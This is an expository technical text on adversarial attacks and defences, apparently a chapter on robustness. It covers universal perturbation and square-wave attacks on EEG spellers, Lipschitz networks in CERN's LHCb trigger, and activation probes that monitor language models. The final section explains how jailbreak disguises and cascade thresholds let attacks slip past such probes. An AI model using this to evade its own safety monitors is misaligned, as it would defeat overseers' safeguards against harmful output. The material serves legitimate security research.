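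When an alert proves genuine, the bank can immediately switch to a stricter threshold or to a fallback model that uses none of the features under attack. The fallback model is usually less accurate, but the bank can prepare and test it in advance and doesn't have to wait for new labels.

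## Brain–computer spellers and attacks prepared before the signal arrives

A brain–computer speller classifies a signal that is still arriving, so an attacker who records the whole signal before working out the best change to it is too late to make that change. Attackers have more time with an email or a payment record, which is complete before a model scores it.

### From scalp recordings to letters

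A speller lets a person type by looking at characters on a screen. It is particularly useful to people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who may have no other way to communicate. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), small voltages that change with brain activity. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues attacked the two main types of speller.

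A P300 speller shows a grid of characters in six rows and six columns, which light up one at a time in random order. When the character the user is looking at lights up, the brain produces a P300, a rise in voltage about 250 to 500 milliseconds later. A classifier scores the 600 milliseconds of signal after each flash for this response, and the speller types the character where the best-scoring row and column cross. One flash is rarely enough, so in the main dataset each row and column flashed up to 15 times. With a flash every 175 milliseconds, a character could take 31.5 seconds.

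A steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP) speller is much faster. All 40 characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency between 8 and 15.8 Hz, and the frequency of the character the user is looking at shows up in the user's EEG. The speller in this study needed 1.25 seconds of signal to identify a character.

Both spellers used classical methods. The P300 model first applies 16 spatial filters, which are weighted sums of the electrode signals, with weights chosen to make the P300 stand out. It then computes covariances, which measure how the filtered signals vary together and how closely they follow the average responses in the training data. Finally, it transforms the covariances into a form suitable for a linear model and uses logistic regression to predict whether the flash produced a P300.

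The SSVEP speller uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA). For each candidate frequency, it builds sine and cosine waves at that frequency and its multiples, then finds the weighted sum of electrode signals that correlates best with some mixture of these waves. It picks the frequency with the highest correlation. It calculates new weights for every signal, so an attacker has no fixed weights to copy.

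### One change for every signal

A per-input attack such as PGD needs the whole signal before it can search for the best change. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the trade-off between observing more of the signal and having less of it left to change. An attacker who watches the first 400 of the 600 milliseconds after a flash can change only the last third.

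Zhang and colleagues' attacker prepares a single template in advance from recorded signals x₁, …, xₘ:

δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L(x₁ + δ, c) + … + L(xₘ + δ, c).

Here c is the class the attacker wants and L is the loss for that class. A per-input attack would minimise only the term for the current signal. The attacker adds the template to every new signal from its first moment, without knowing what the signal will be. The template is the counterpart of the word list that works on most spam messages. Against a linear score w·x + b, it works as well as a per-input attack, because the most damaging direction is the same for every input. With a curved boundary, the best direction varies between inputs, so the template is a compromise.

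For the P300 speller, Zhang and colleagues approximated the classifier's decision boundary as flat. For each recorded flash without a P300, they computed the direction in which the model's probability of a P300 rises fastest. They scaled these directions to equal length, added them up, and kept only the frequencies from 0.1 to 15 Hz in the first 350 milliseconds. To make the speller type Z, the attacker adds the result to the signal whenever the row or column containing Z lights up.

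The model isn't linear, and Zhang and colleagues were surprised by how well the attack worked. It may work well because some of the covariances compare the incoming signal with stored average responses. Adding a template changes each of these covariances by an amount that doesn't depend on the signal, at least until the later transformation.

The SSVEP template maximises

tr S(x₁ + δ, Y) + … + tr S(xₘ + δ, Y) − α‖δ‖,

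where Y holds the reference waves for the attacker's character and α sets the penalty on large templates. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix S is the squared correlation that the speller uses. Its gradient is hard to compute, so the attack raises the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which puts a floor under the largest one. Zhang and colleagues also restricted the template to 7–90 Hz, the band that the speller's own filter lets through.

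An attack on a live signal can also use prediction instead of a template. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) trains a network to predict, from the speech so far, which sound will disrupt speech recognition a moment later. The attack adapts to the speaker, but the network must finish its calculation before that moment arrives.

### How often the attacker chose the letter

The study measures the template's size as a signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels. At 20 dB, the signal has ten times the amplitude of the perturbation, and at 25 dB about 18 times. The P300 templates had ratios of 26 to 30 dB over the whole recording of a character. Within the altered periods alone, the perturbation was stronger, with ratios of about 21 dB for user A and 25 dB for user B. The SSVEP templates had ratios of about 25 dB. In plots of the signals, the altered and original traces almost completely overlap.

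A longer version of the study, *Tiny Noise Can Make an EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface Speller Output Anything* (2020), adds a test on eight people with ALS, with 10 flashes per row and column. The table's rows for eight users are averages calculated from the individual results. All figures are percentages of characters.

| Speller and users | Correct, no attack | Correct, random noise | Correct, under attack | Attacker's character |
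|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, user A, 5 flashes | 64 | 65 | 7 | 83 |
| P300, user A, 15 flashes | 91 | 92 | 4 | 95 |
| P300, user B, 5 flashes | 79 | 79 | 11 | 71 |
| P300, user B, 15 flashes | 93 | 91 | 5 | 91 |
| P300, eight users with ALS | 96 | 94 | 30 | 55 |
| SSVEP, eight users | 87 | 86 | 22 | 80 |

About 3% of characters stay correct even under a perfect attack, because the attacker sometimes wants the same character as the user.

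Random noise of similar power had almost no effect, as with other models that have many inputs. The template alters 84 samples from each of 64 electrodes, or 5,376 values, so on a linear score with equal weights it could do about 73 times as much as noise. (The real ratio is lower, since filtering makes neighbouring samples move together.)

More flashes made the speller more accurate, but they also helped the attacker. Random errors tend to cancel over many flashes, while the template shifts the score in the same direction every time.

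Individual results varied widely around these averages. The attacker chose the character every time for three of the SSVEP users but only 17% of the time for another. Among the users with ALS, the rate ranged from 3% to 100%. The eight SSVEP users were the most accurate of 35, so the results may not hold for people with weaker signals.

### When the template arrives late

A template has its full effect on a linear score only if its peaks coincide with the positive weights and its troughs with the negative ones. Suppose the template and the weights both follow a 5 Hz wave, which repeats every 200 milliseconds. A template that arrives 50 milliseconds late then has no net effect, and one that arrives 100 milliseconds late moves the score in the wrong direction.

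As the delay in the attack grew, the P300 speller quickly went back to producing the user's characters instead of the attacker's. Each template also continues into the next flash, where it is out of sync and acts like random noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that hiding the timing of the flashes may help protect P300 spellers. The attacker must also know which row or column is flashing, since the order is random, but anyone who can see the screen could learn both this and the timing.

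The SSVEP template was much less sensitive to delay. Delaying a 13 Hz wave changes only its phase, and a 13 Hz wave of any phase is a mixture of a sine and a cosine at that frequency. CCA fits the best such mixture, so it detects the delayed wave as easily as the original.

An even simpler attack exploits this by adding a square wave at the frequency of the character the attacker wants typed (Bian, Meng and Wu, 2022, *SSVEP-based brain-computer interfaces are vulnerable to square wave attacks*). According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, with any starting phase, and survived the usual preprocessing. The attacker needs to know only the character's frequency and doesn't need training data or optimisation.

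Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, made templates for small neural networks that take the signal directly as input. They also tried shorter templates that use fewer electrodes and can be placed anywhere in the signal. The review reports that these generally worked, but became less effective as they got smaller.

### Other users and other classifiers

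A template made for one person's P300 speller had almost no effect on another person's, while SSVEP templates usually transferred. This is probably because a P300 template depends on the individual's brain responses, whereas the SSVEP flicker frequencies are the same for everyone. An attacker who wants to control a P300 speller therefore needs recordings from its user.

Changing the classifier partly protected the P300 speller. The same templates produced the attacker's character 38% of the time on average for the users with ALS, down from 55%, when the speller used a simpler model that fed spatially filtered signals directly into logistic regression.

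The attack on the SSVEP speller worked better against filter-bank CCA, which repeats the analysis on several frequency bands, than against plain CCA. Templates made for plain CCA produced the attacker's character 80% of the time against plain CCA and 97% of the time against filter-bank CCA. For the user whose speller the attack had controlled only 17% of the time, the rate rose to 90%. Filter-bank CCA resisted random periodic noise better, so choosing a speller by that measure would have favoured the one that was easier to attack.

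### Alignment and adversarial training

EEG signals vary between days and between people, which complicates any defence based on training. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) notes that adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary signals, but that aligning the data first can prevent this.

Alignment puts recording sessions on a common scale. If X₁, …, X_N are the signals from one session, with a row for each electrode, the method computes their average covariance and uses it to rescale each signal:

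R = (1/N)(X₁X₁ᵀ + … + X_N X_Nᵀ), X̃ᵢ = R^(−1/2) Xᵢ.

After alignment, the average covariance is the same in every session. For example, if one electrode had better contact on Tuesday and recorded twice the voltage, alignment removes the difference. The method needs no labels, and a live system can update R after each new signal.

Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, applied the two methods together to three neural networks. The smallest, EEGNet, has about 1,700 parameters. The table shows how well it detected responses to single flashes or similar events in two datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. The attack was AutoAttack, which combines four methods, and it could change each value by up to 0.05 standard deviations.

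| Training of EEGNet | Dataset 1, unaltered | Dataset 1, attacked | Dataset 2, unaltered | Dataset 2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.4 | 43.9 | 85.0 | 34.8 |
| Adversarial | 60.4 | 49.8 | 85.7 | 58.3 |
| Alignment only | 67.2 | 38.7 | 84.4 | 66.9 |
| Alignment and adversarial | 69.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 77.3 |

The combination did best in every column, including on unaltered signals. Alignment alone made the model less robust on the first dataset and more robust on the second. The attacks changed the signals after alignment, so the same budget could mean a different change at the electrodes. The comparison between the last two rows is safer, and there adversarial training added 21 and 10 percentage points under attack. Part of the combination's advantage over adversarial training alone may come from the training budget, which was 0.05 with alignment and 0.01 without.

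A change of 0.05 standard deviations in every value corresponds to about 26 dB, close to the size of the speller templates over a whole character. These attacks adapted to each input, so they were harder to withstand than a fixed template of the same size. Even so, 59.8% is not far above chance, and the errors a template causes would not cancel out over repeated flashes.

Newer work also concentrates on neural networks. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) reports that a lightweight network did better than EEGNet and two other networks under gradient attacks on two datasets. As the malware experiments showed, testing only with gradient attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. *SAFE* (2026) reports that earlier work improved resistance to black-box attacks by combining adversarial training with a detector for altered signals.

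Chen and colleagues leave classical classifiers to future research, although Zhang and colleagues say such methods dominate practical spellers. Spatial filters followed directly by logistic regression compute a linear score, so the exact distance formula and the penalties on large weights should apply with little change.

Stricter filtering is less promising because a filter that removed either template would also remove the signal the speller uses. The P300 is a slow wave in the same band as its template, and the SSVEP template has the same frequency as a genuine character.

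### From recordings to a working headset

Zhang and colleagues added their templates in software to public recordings, so no user saw the wrong letters appear. A live user would probably notice and stop. The attack could still seriously harm someone with no other way to communicate, because doctors might conclude that the patient can't respond. An attacker could also wait for an important moment and change only a few letters.

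The laboratory attacker had the model and recordings from the same user, knew the exact timing, and could change each electrode's signal separately. Someone with that much control over the speller's computer could change the typed text directly. The attack makes more sense for someone who can reach only the connection between the headset and the computer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* cites research that used a Bluetooth interception tool to capture and modify data from a consumer EEG headset.

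An attacker using radio doesn't need access to the data stream. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma injected false brain waves into EEG equipment by radio, which they describe as the first remote hack of an EEG device at the physical layer. The P300 template requires a different waveform on each of 64 electrodes, which would be hard to produce with a transmitter. The square wave used against SSVEP spellers can be the same on every electrode and start at any time, so these spellers are probably the easier target.

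An attacker may not need to alter the signal directly. *Adversarial Stimuli* (2022) changed what the user saw while using a different kind of interface, which detects imagined movements. This made the interface less accurate but did not let the attacker choose its output.

According to *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), average patients are likely to face mostly opportunistic attackers with little skill, while prominent people are likely to face more targeted attacks. Most opportunists could not make a P300 template from a patient's own recordings, but a square wave at a known frequency takes far less skill once the attacker has a way to inject it.

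## Particle-collision triggers at CERN and bounded sensitivity

The classifiers at LHCb, one of the four large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, receive inputs that differ from their training data, even though nobody attacks them. Detector parts move and age, and the simulated collisions used for training never exactly match real ones. Physicists at LHCb have responded by adopting a method from deep-network research that limits how much a model's score can change when its inputs change.

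### Thirty million events a second

Bunches of protons cross inside the detector 40 million times a second. About 30 million of these crossings leave something to reconstruct, according to *The LHCb upgrade I* (2023). Physicists call each one an event, and the system that decides which events to keep is the trigger. In Run 3, the data-taking period that ended in June 2026, LHCb's trigger worked entirely in software and had two stages. (CERN has since shut the collider down for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030.)

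The first stage ran on graphics processors (GPUs). It partly reconstructed every event and passed about one million a second to a disk buffer. The buffer was planned to hold about 30 petabytes, enough for 80 hours of collisions at that rate. Without the first stage, it would have filled in less than three hours, so the trigger had to discard 29 of every 30 events immediately. The second stage ran on ordinary processors and could process an event days or weeks later, as *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (2025) explains. It applied about 1,000 selections, according to *The LHCb Experiment* (2026). Together, the two stages cut the data from 4 terabytes a second to 10 gigabytes a second.

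Neither stage kept the collisions it rejected, so they could not be recovered later, as a blocked message can be when a mail server quarantines it. SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) warns that a model biased by its simulated training data could discard entire classes of events. Much of the evidence of the mistake would be lost with those events.

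### What moves the inputs

Some of the most important selections, the topological triggers, look for particles that contain a beauty quark. Such a particle travels up to about a centimetre before it decays, after about 1.6 trillionths of a second. The trigger combines two or three tracks into a candidate decay and computes features such as their momentum perpendicular to the beam and how clearly they miss the collision point. If a sensor is slightly to one side of the position used by the software, these features are wrong for every event. Poor calibration similarly distorts energies. Errors in the simulation are equally harmful, because the model is then trained on features that real collisions don't quite reproduce.

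A misplaced sensor shifts many events in the same direction, unlike random noise. The brain–computer attacker's template has a similar effect on every signal. The problem is probably worse in the first stage, because LHCb aligns and calibrates the detector after that stage, while the selected events wait in the buffer.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that the mathematics of worst-case perturbations applies whether or not the perturbations are deliberate. A guarantee against every change up to a certain size therefore covers accidents as well as attacks.

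### From boosted trees to bounded networks

In the first two runs, the topological triggers used boosted decision trees, whose scores jump at each threshold. For Run 3, LHCb replaced the trees with small neural networks that Kitouni, Nolte and Williams designed for the purpose in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). The first-stage network has four inputs and three layers of width 20, so it needs fewer than 1,000 multiplications per candidate. It ran four times faster than the boosted trees that had been the Run 3 baseline. The second-stage networks are larger, with hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units.

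What distinguishes these networks is a fixed Lipschitz constant K, an upper bound on how fast the score f can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖₁ for all inputs x and x′.

For a linear model, the smallest possible K in the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) is the largest absolute weight, which is also the divisor in the linear example at the start.

The constant that bounds a network's sensitivity is the product of the limits on each layer's weights. Suppose the features change by 0.3 in total. If no weight in the first layer is larger than 1 in absolute value, no unit in that layer can change by more than 0.3. If the absolute weights entering each unit of the second layer add up to at most 2, those units can change by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the same sum is at most 1 in the third layer, the maximum stays at 0.6. The constant for this network is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

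The layers can share the constant K equally. With three layers and K = 2, each layer's limit is the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. If the weights entering a unit are 1.5, −0.9 and 0.6, their absolute values add up to 3.0, so the training program shrinks them to 0.63, −0.38 and 0.25. It repeats this at every training step. The trigger then uses the shrunken weights, so the limit adds no work when the network classifies an event.

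Every network built from standard layers (apart from attention layers) also has a Lipschitz constant, but multiplying its layer bounds after training usually gives a number far too large to be useful. Limiting the weights during training keeps this number small, but it causes a problem for the many networks that apply max(0, z) to each unit. This function passes on changes only when z is positive, so a network with limited weights loses sensitivity at every layer. It can't even represent the absolute value |x| with K = 1, although the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1.

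LHCb's networks therefore use GroupSort, an operation from *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) that sorts a layer's outputs in ascending order, either all together or within groups. Sorting x and −x, for example, gives −|x| and |x|. If each number in a list changes by at most 0.3, each entry in the sorted list also changes by at most 0.3, so sorting preserves the bound. Sorting also keeps every value, and Kitouni and colleagues found that small networks with GroupSort could learn complicated boundaries.

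### The safe radius

The bound turns each score into a certificate. Suppose the trigger keeps a candidate if its score is at least t, and candidate x scores f(x) > t. After any change to the features, the new score is at least

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − K‖x − x′‖₁,

which is still at least t as long as ‖x − x′‖₁ ≤ (f(x) − t)/K. The same argument works for a rejected candidate with the signs reversed, except that the change must be strictly smaller. The safe radius is therefore

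r = |f(x) − t| / K.

If a candidate scores 1.1, the threshold is 0.5 and the sensitivity bound K is 2, the radius is (1.1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.3. The trigger keeps the candidate if one feature changes by 0.3, or if three features change by 0.1 each. A total change of 0.4 may or may not flip the decision, because the score may change more slowly near this candidate than K allows. For a linear model and an attacker who can change every feature, the same formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

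Calculating the certificate takes one subtraction and one division after the network has produced its score. But as Brau and colleagues stress, the certificate proves only that a decision is stable. If the network confidently rejects a genuine beauty decay, the certificate guarantees that small changes will not reverse that decision.

A small K does not by itself make a classifier more robust, because halving every score halves both the gap and K and leaves the radius unchanged. Limiting K helps by changing how the network trains. The usual loss functions keep falling as the scores of correctly classified examples grow, and an unconstrained network can raise those scores by making its slopes steeper. With K fixed, an example can get a large score only if it is far from the boundary. The choice of loss can also matter. On a toy problem with two cleanly separated classes, Kitouni and colleagues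 found that standard losses gave a bounded network a poor boundary, because the network could never reach the scores those losses required. They did not see this problem with data like LHCb's, which has few features and overlapping classes.

In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) tried a range of values for the constants and chose 1.75 for the network that examines pairs of tracks and 2.0 for the one that examines triples. They wanted each network to find as many simulated beauty decays as possible without its score changing much when a feature moved by no more than the detector's measurement error. That error is a better basis for a perturbation budget than most of the security studies had, because physicists can measure it.

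### Scores that rise with distance and momentum

Physicists also want the trigger to favour extreme candidates, even when the training data would lead a classifier to reject them. Particles that strike detector material can produce tracks that start far from the collision point, and fake tracks, which the software reconstructs from unrelated signals, can appear to have very high momentum. Both are labelled as background in the simulated training data. Genuine beauty particles rarely live for more than about 10 trillionths of a second, so an unconstrained network learns to reject the candidates that travelled furthest. This lets it keep more ordinary beauty decays, but it would also reject a new kind of particle with a longer lifetime, which some theories of dark matter predict. No training set can include such particles, because nobody knows their properties.

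Kitouni and colleagues solved this by making the score monotone in chosen features. They train a bounded network g with constant λ, then add a linear term:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen features).

The slope of g in any single feature lies between −λ and λ. Adding λ gives a slope between 0 and 2λ, so f never falls when a chosen feature rises. With λ = 2, for example, g might fall by 1.5 for each unit of distance in a region full of background, but f still rises by 0.5. The guarantee also holds far outside the training data.

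*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) explains that the bound has to use the ℓ₁ norm for this to work well. To make f ignore two features in some region, g must have slope −λ in both at once. An ℓ₁ bound allows this because it limits each slope separately. A Euclidean bound does not, because it limits the combined length of the slopes to λ, and two slopes of −λ have a combined length of about 1.41λ. Under that bound, f would have to keep rising in at least one of the two features, whether or not the data supported it.

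Monotone boosted trees, which some malware scanners use against attackers who can only add content, also kept the long-lived particles. But their score changes in steps, so the share of particles they keep can change sharply at certain momenta, and physicists who measure how many particles occur at each momentum have to correct for those jumps. The monotone network has a smooth boundary. In a simplified version of the task with two features, it kept a nearly constant share of particles at all lifetimes above a few trillionths of a second, and lost a few per cent of beauty decays overall.

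The monotonicity guarantee covers only the features chosen for it. In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) made the score monotone in 4 of 9 features for the two-track trigger and 7 of 17 for the three-track trigger. On a type of decay absent from training, the two-track network kept more of the particles that had travelled furthest than an unconstrained network did. Its efficiency still dropped at the greatest distances, where the features without this guarantee looked more like background.

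Monotonicity also shrinks the certified radius. The slope in a chosen feature can now reach 2λ, so with λ = 2 and a gap of 0.6, the safe radius for a fall in that feature is 0.15 instead of 0.3. A rise of any size can't cause a selected candidate to be rejected. The momentum features in the topological triggers are in GeV, so the radius for them is 0.15 GeV. In the trigger for triples, an error in one track's momentum can change six of the monotone features at once, and six falls of 0.025 GeV use up the whole radius. The certificate applies to the numbers that the network receives, so one faulty measurement may count several times, just as padding a network packet can change several features.

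The networks can be very small. On a public dataset of loan defaults, Nolte and colleagues trained a monotone network with 69 parameters, whose score they set to rise with past bankruptcies and fall with income. It was 65.3% accurate, while an earlier certified monotone network needed 8,502 parameters to reach 65.2%. The comparison measured accuracy only on unaltered records.

### Identifying muons and electrons

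The best test of the bound so far is a September 2026 paper on identifying muons and electrons in the first stage of the trigger. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson et al., 2026) describes one network for each particle. The muon network has five layers of width 10 and five inputs, which mostly measure how well a track lines up with hits in the muon stations behind thick iron absorbers. The electron network has four layers of width 12 and six inputs, which describe the shower of particles that an electron sets off in the calorimeter, a detector that measures energy.

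Each network has about 500 parameters, which take up about 2 kilobytes. In a speed test on a single GPU, the whole first stage processed 78,000 events a second, or one every 13 microseconds on average. The muon network took 0.09 microseconds of this and the electron network 0.08, together about 1.3% of the total. These times are averages over large batches of tracks that the GPU processes in parallel. The system has to meet a total rate rather than a 13-microsecond deadline for each event, and about 385 such GPUs would keep up with 30 million events a second.

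Casais Vidal and colleagues chose the smallest Lipschitz constant that didn't reduce performance on validation data. They compared each network with an otherwise identical one whose Lipschitz constant was too large to have any effect. The two performed identically on undistorted simulated data. They imitated a faulty detector by shifting two muon stations in opposite directions and recomputing the inputs. For electrons, they made the showers wider. They measured efficiency, the share of genuine muons or electrons that a network identifies, with the rate of false identifications fixed at 10% for muons and 2.5% for electrons.

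| Simulated distortion | Bounded network | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Muon stations each shifted by 20 mm | 83% | 75% |
| Electron showers 30% wider | 81% | 76% |

At the larger distortions, the bounded networks missed 17% of muons and 19% of electrons, compared with 25% and 24% for the unbounded networks. But a shift of 20 millimetres is far larger than anyone expects during data taking, and small distortions barely affected either type of network. The older muon selection, which relied on a single measure of how well the track matched the hits, was much more fragile. Its efficiency fell from 75% to 49% when the stations moved by 10 millimetres. For realistic faults, combining several features therefore seems to have improved robustness more than the bound did.

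A tighter bound would have helped more against large distortions but reduced accuracy under normal conditions. Casais Vidal and colleagues decided against it, though they think it may become worthwhile after the upgrade, when they expect the detector's response to degrade significantly during data taking.

All these results come from simulation. The networks also ran stably in the real trigger, but the paper doesn't measure their efficiency on real collisions. It also doesn't report certified radii, which would be hard to translate into millimetres. One of the muon inputs is the logarithm of a sum of squared distances between the track and the hits. A 20-millimetre shift that increases one distance from 5 to 25 millimetres multiplies its square by 25, but the same shift from 100 to 120 millimetres multiplies it by only 1.44. The same fault can therefore perturb this input much more for one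 track than for another.

### Drift and attack

A misplaced detector station shifts a model's features in a direction set by the geometry, whereas an attacker chooses the direction that lowers the score most. But when a model has few features, a planned attack has only a small advantage over random changes, as the comparison with colour images showed. For a linear score with equal weights and the muon network's five inputs, the advantage is a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Protecting against the worst case therefore requires little more than protecting against typical errors, which may partly explain why the bound reduced performance so little.

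Attackers also choose the size of the change. LHCb's engineers know roughly how far a station can move, but a fraudster or malware author will exceed any guaranteed radius if the altered payment still goes through or the altered file still runs. The monotone term protects against changes of any size in its protected direction, so a monotone Lipschitz network could in principle withstand unlimited additions to a file as well as small changes of other kinds. The LHCb studies did not test this. Kitouni and colleagues state that a bounded slope makes a network more robust to adversarial attacks. This follows from the theorem if the gaps are large enough, but they ran no attacks to measure the improvement.

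The closest experimental evidence comes from image classifiers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two networks of similar accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked both with increasingly large perturbations. The network with the bounded Lipschitz constant lost accuracy more gradually. The tiny trigger networks could plausibly show the same pattern, but they use a handful of engineered features instead of thousands of pixels, and image results have been a poor guide to tabular models elsewhere.

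Physicists do use adversarial attacks in other parts of their work, to measure how sensitive a classifier is to errors. In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) proposed using them to estimate errors that ordinary checks on a classifier miss. A deliberately chosen change to the input should do more damage than an accidental error of the same size, so its effect can serve as a rough upper limit. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (2022) used attacks to stand in for subtle simulation errors, such as misaligned or badly calibrated detectors, and found that adversarial training reduced their effect on a classifier of particle jets. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) searches for changes that standard validation can't detect. If these changes fool a classifier more often than the known uncertainties would explain, physicists should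 look for something they have overlooked or report a larger uncertainty.

The same kind of search would be easy to run on the muon and electron networks. With five or six inputs and a few dozen units, they are probably small enough for an exact solver like those used on tree ensembles. The solver could find the smallest change that flips each decision, which would show how much of that distance the certificate guarantees and how much protection the bound adds against a deliberate attacker.

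## Activation probes that monitor language models

The trigger networks at LHCb take a few inputs that physicists designed. A classifier that monitors a language model may take more than a hundred thousand inputs, which nobody designed because they are numbers the language model computes anyway while it writes an answer.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these lists to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. It produces a new score at each token, so the provider can stop a harmful answer partway through.

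Providers add such monitors because training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't work reliably. People keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network. A second language model can check each conversation, but this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

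### A weighted sum at every token

The simplest probe is a linear score. With hₜ for the activations at token t,

sₜ = w·hₜ + b, pₜ = 1/(1 + exp(−sₜ)),

where pₜ is the estimated probability of harm. The list hₜ can come from one layer or join the lists from several. At the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used all the layers of a Claude model. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and probes on fewer layers let more through.

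The probe needs little computation because it reuses activations that the language model has already computed. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, a probe that reads every layer has 188,416 inputs and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

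Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the Anthropic probe averages them over 16 tokens during training. If one harmless word scores 8 and the fifteen tokens before it score −2 each, the average is −1.4 and nothing happens. In use, the probe replaces this average with an exponential moving average,

mₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁,

which requires storing only one number between tokens. The constant α sets how much the newest token counts.

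Another problem is that the training labels cover whole exchanges. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, since half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to exp(s̄ₜ), where s̄ₜ is the averaged score. A token at −4 gets about a thousandth of the weight of a token at 3, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

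### Reaching the probe through the model

An attacker can't set the probe's inputs one by one, because they are activations that the language model computes from the attacker's text. Direct control of the activations could make the probe an easy target. It has 188,416 inputs, more than the colour image in the first section, and with equal weights a planned change to them would move the score √188,416, or about 434, times as far as random noise of the same size.

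The linear distance formula still gives a safe radius for the activations, |sₜ| divided by the length of w, but it is of very little use for determining which changes to the text are safe. Language models are built from standard attention layers, whose sensitivity has no limit like the one in LHCb's networks. Text also has no equivalent of a small change to a pixel, since replacing even one token is a jump. Rewriting a paragraph might barely move the activations, while adding a few strange characters might move them far outside the radius. Most points inside the radius correspond to no text, so a search in activation space can find evasions that no text could produce.

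Attackers are also constrained because the network that supplies the probe's inputs has to write the answer, and a disguise that confuses the network makes the answer less useful. Malware authors face the same problem when a change to a file stops it from running. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect by applying two disguises, of the kind that had beaten their previous safeguards, to a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

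A probe learns only the directions in activation space that its training examples used. A model may have to represent harmful intent in order to help with a harmful request, but it could represent an unusual request in directions that the probe gives no weight.

### Cheap first, expensive second

A probe can screen every conversation without making the final decision alone. In Anthropic's system, when the probe's score for an exchange passes a fairly low threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange. This classifier is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, trained for the task. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −2, the final score is 0.75.

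Adding the probe's score to the small classifier's works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their scores agreed less than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute.

The company ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

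| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

Compute use fell about fortyfold, from 150 to 3.5. The probe accounts for only part of this drop, since a newer text classifier already needed about a third as much compute as the old one.

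The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on compute use. If the last system had been no better than the first, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. One can be fairly confident that the system using less compute is not much worse than those using more, but less confident that it is better.

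A cascade also misses any attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold, because the attack never reaches the text classifier. The first threshold therefore has to be low, which is practical only because a false alarm at that stage uses a little computing time instead of causing a refusal.

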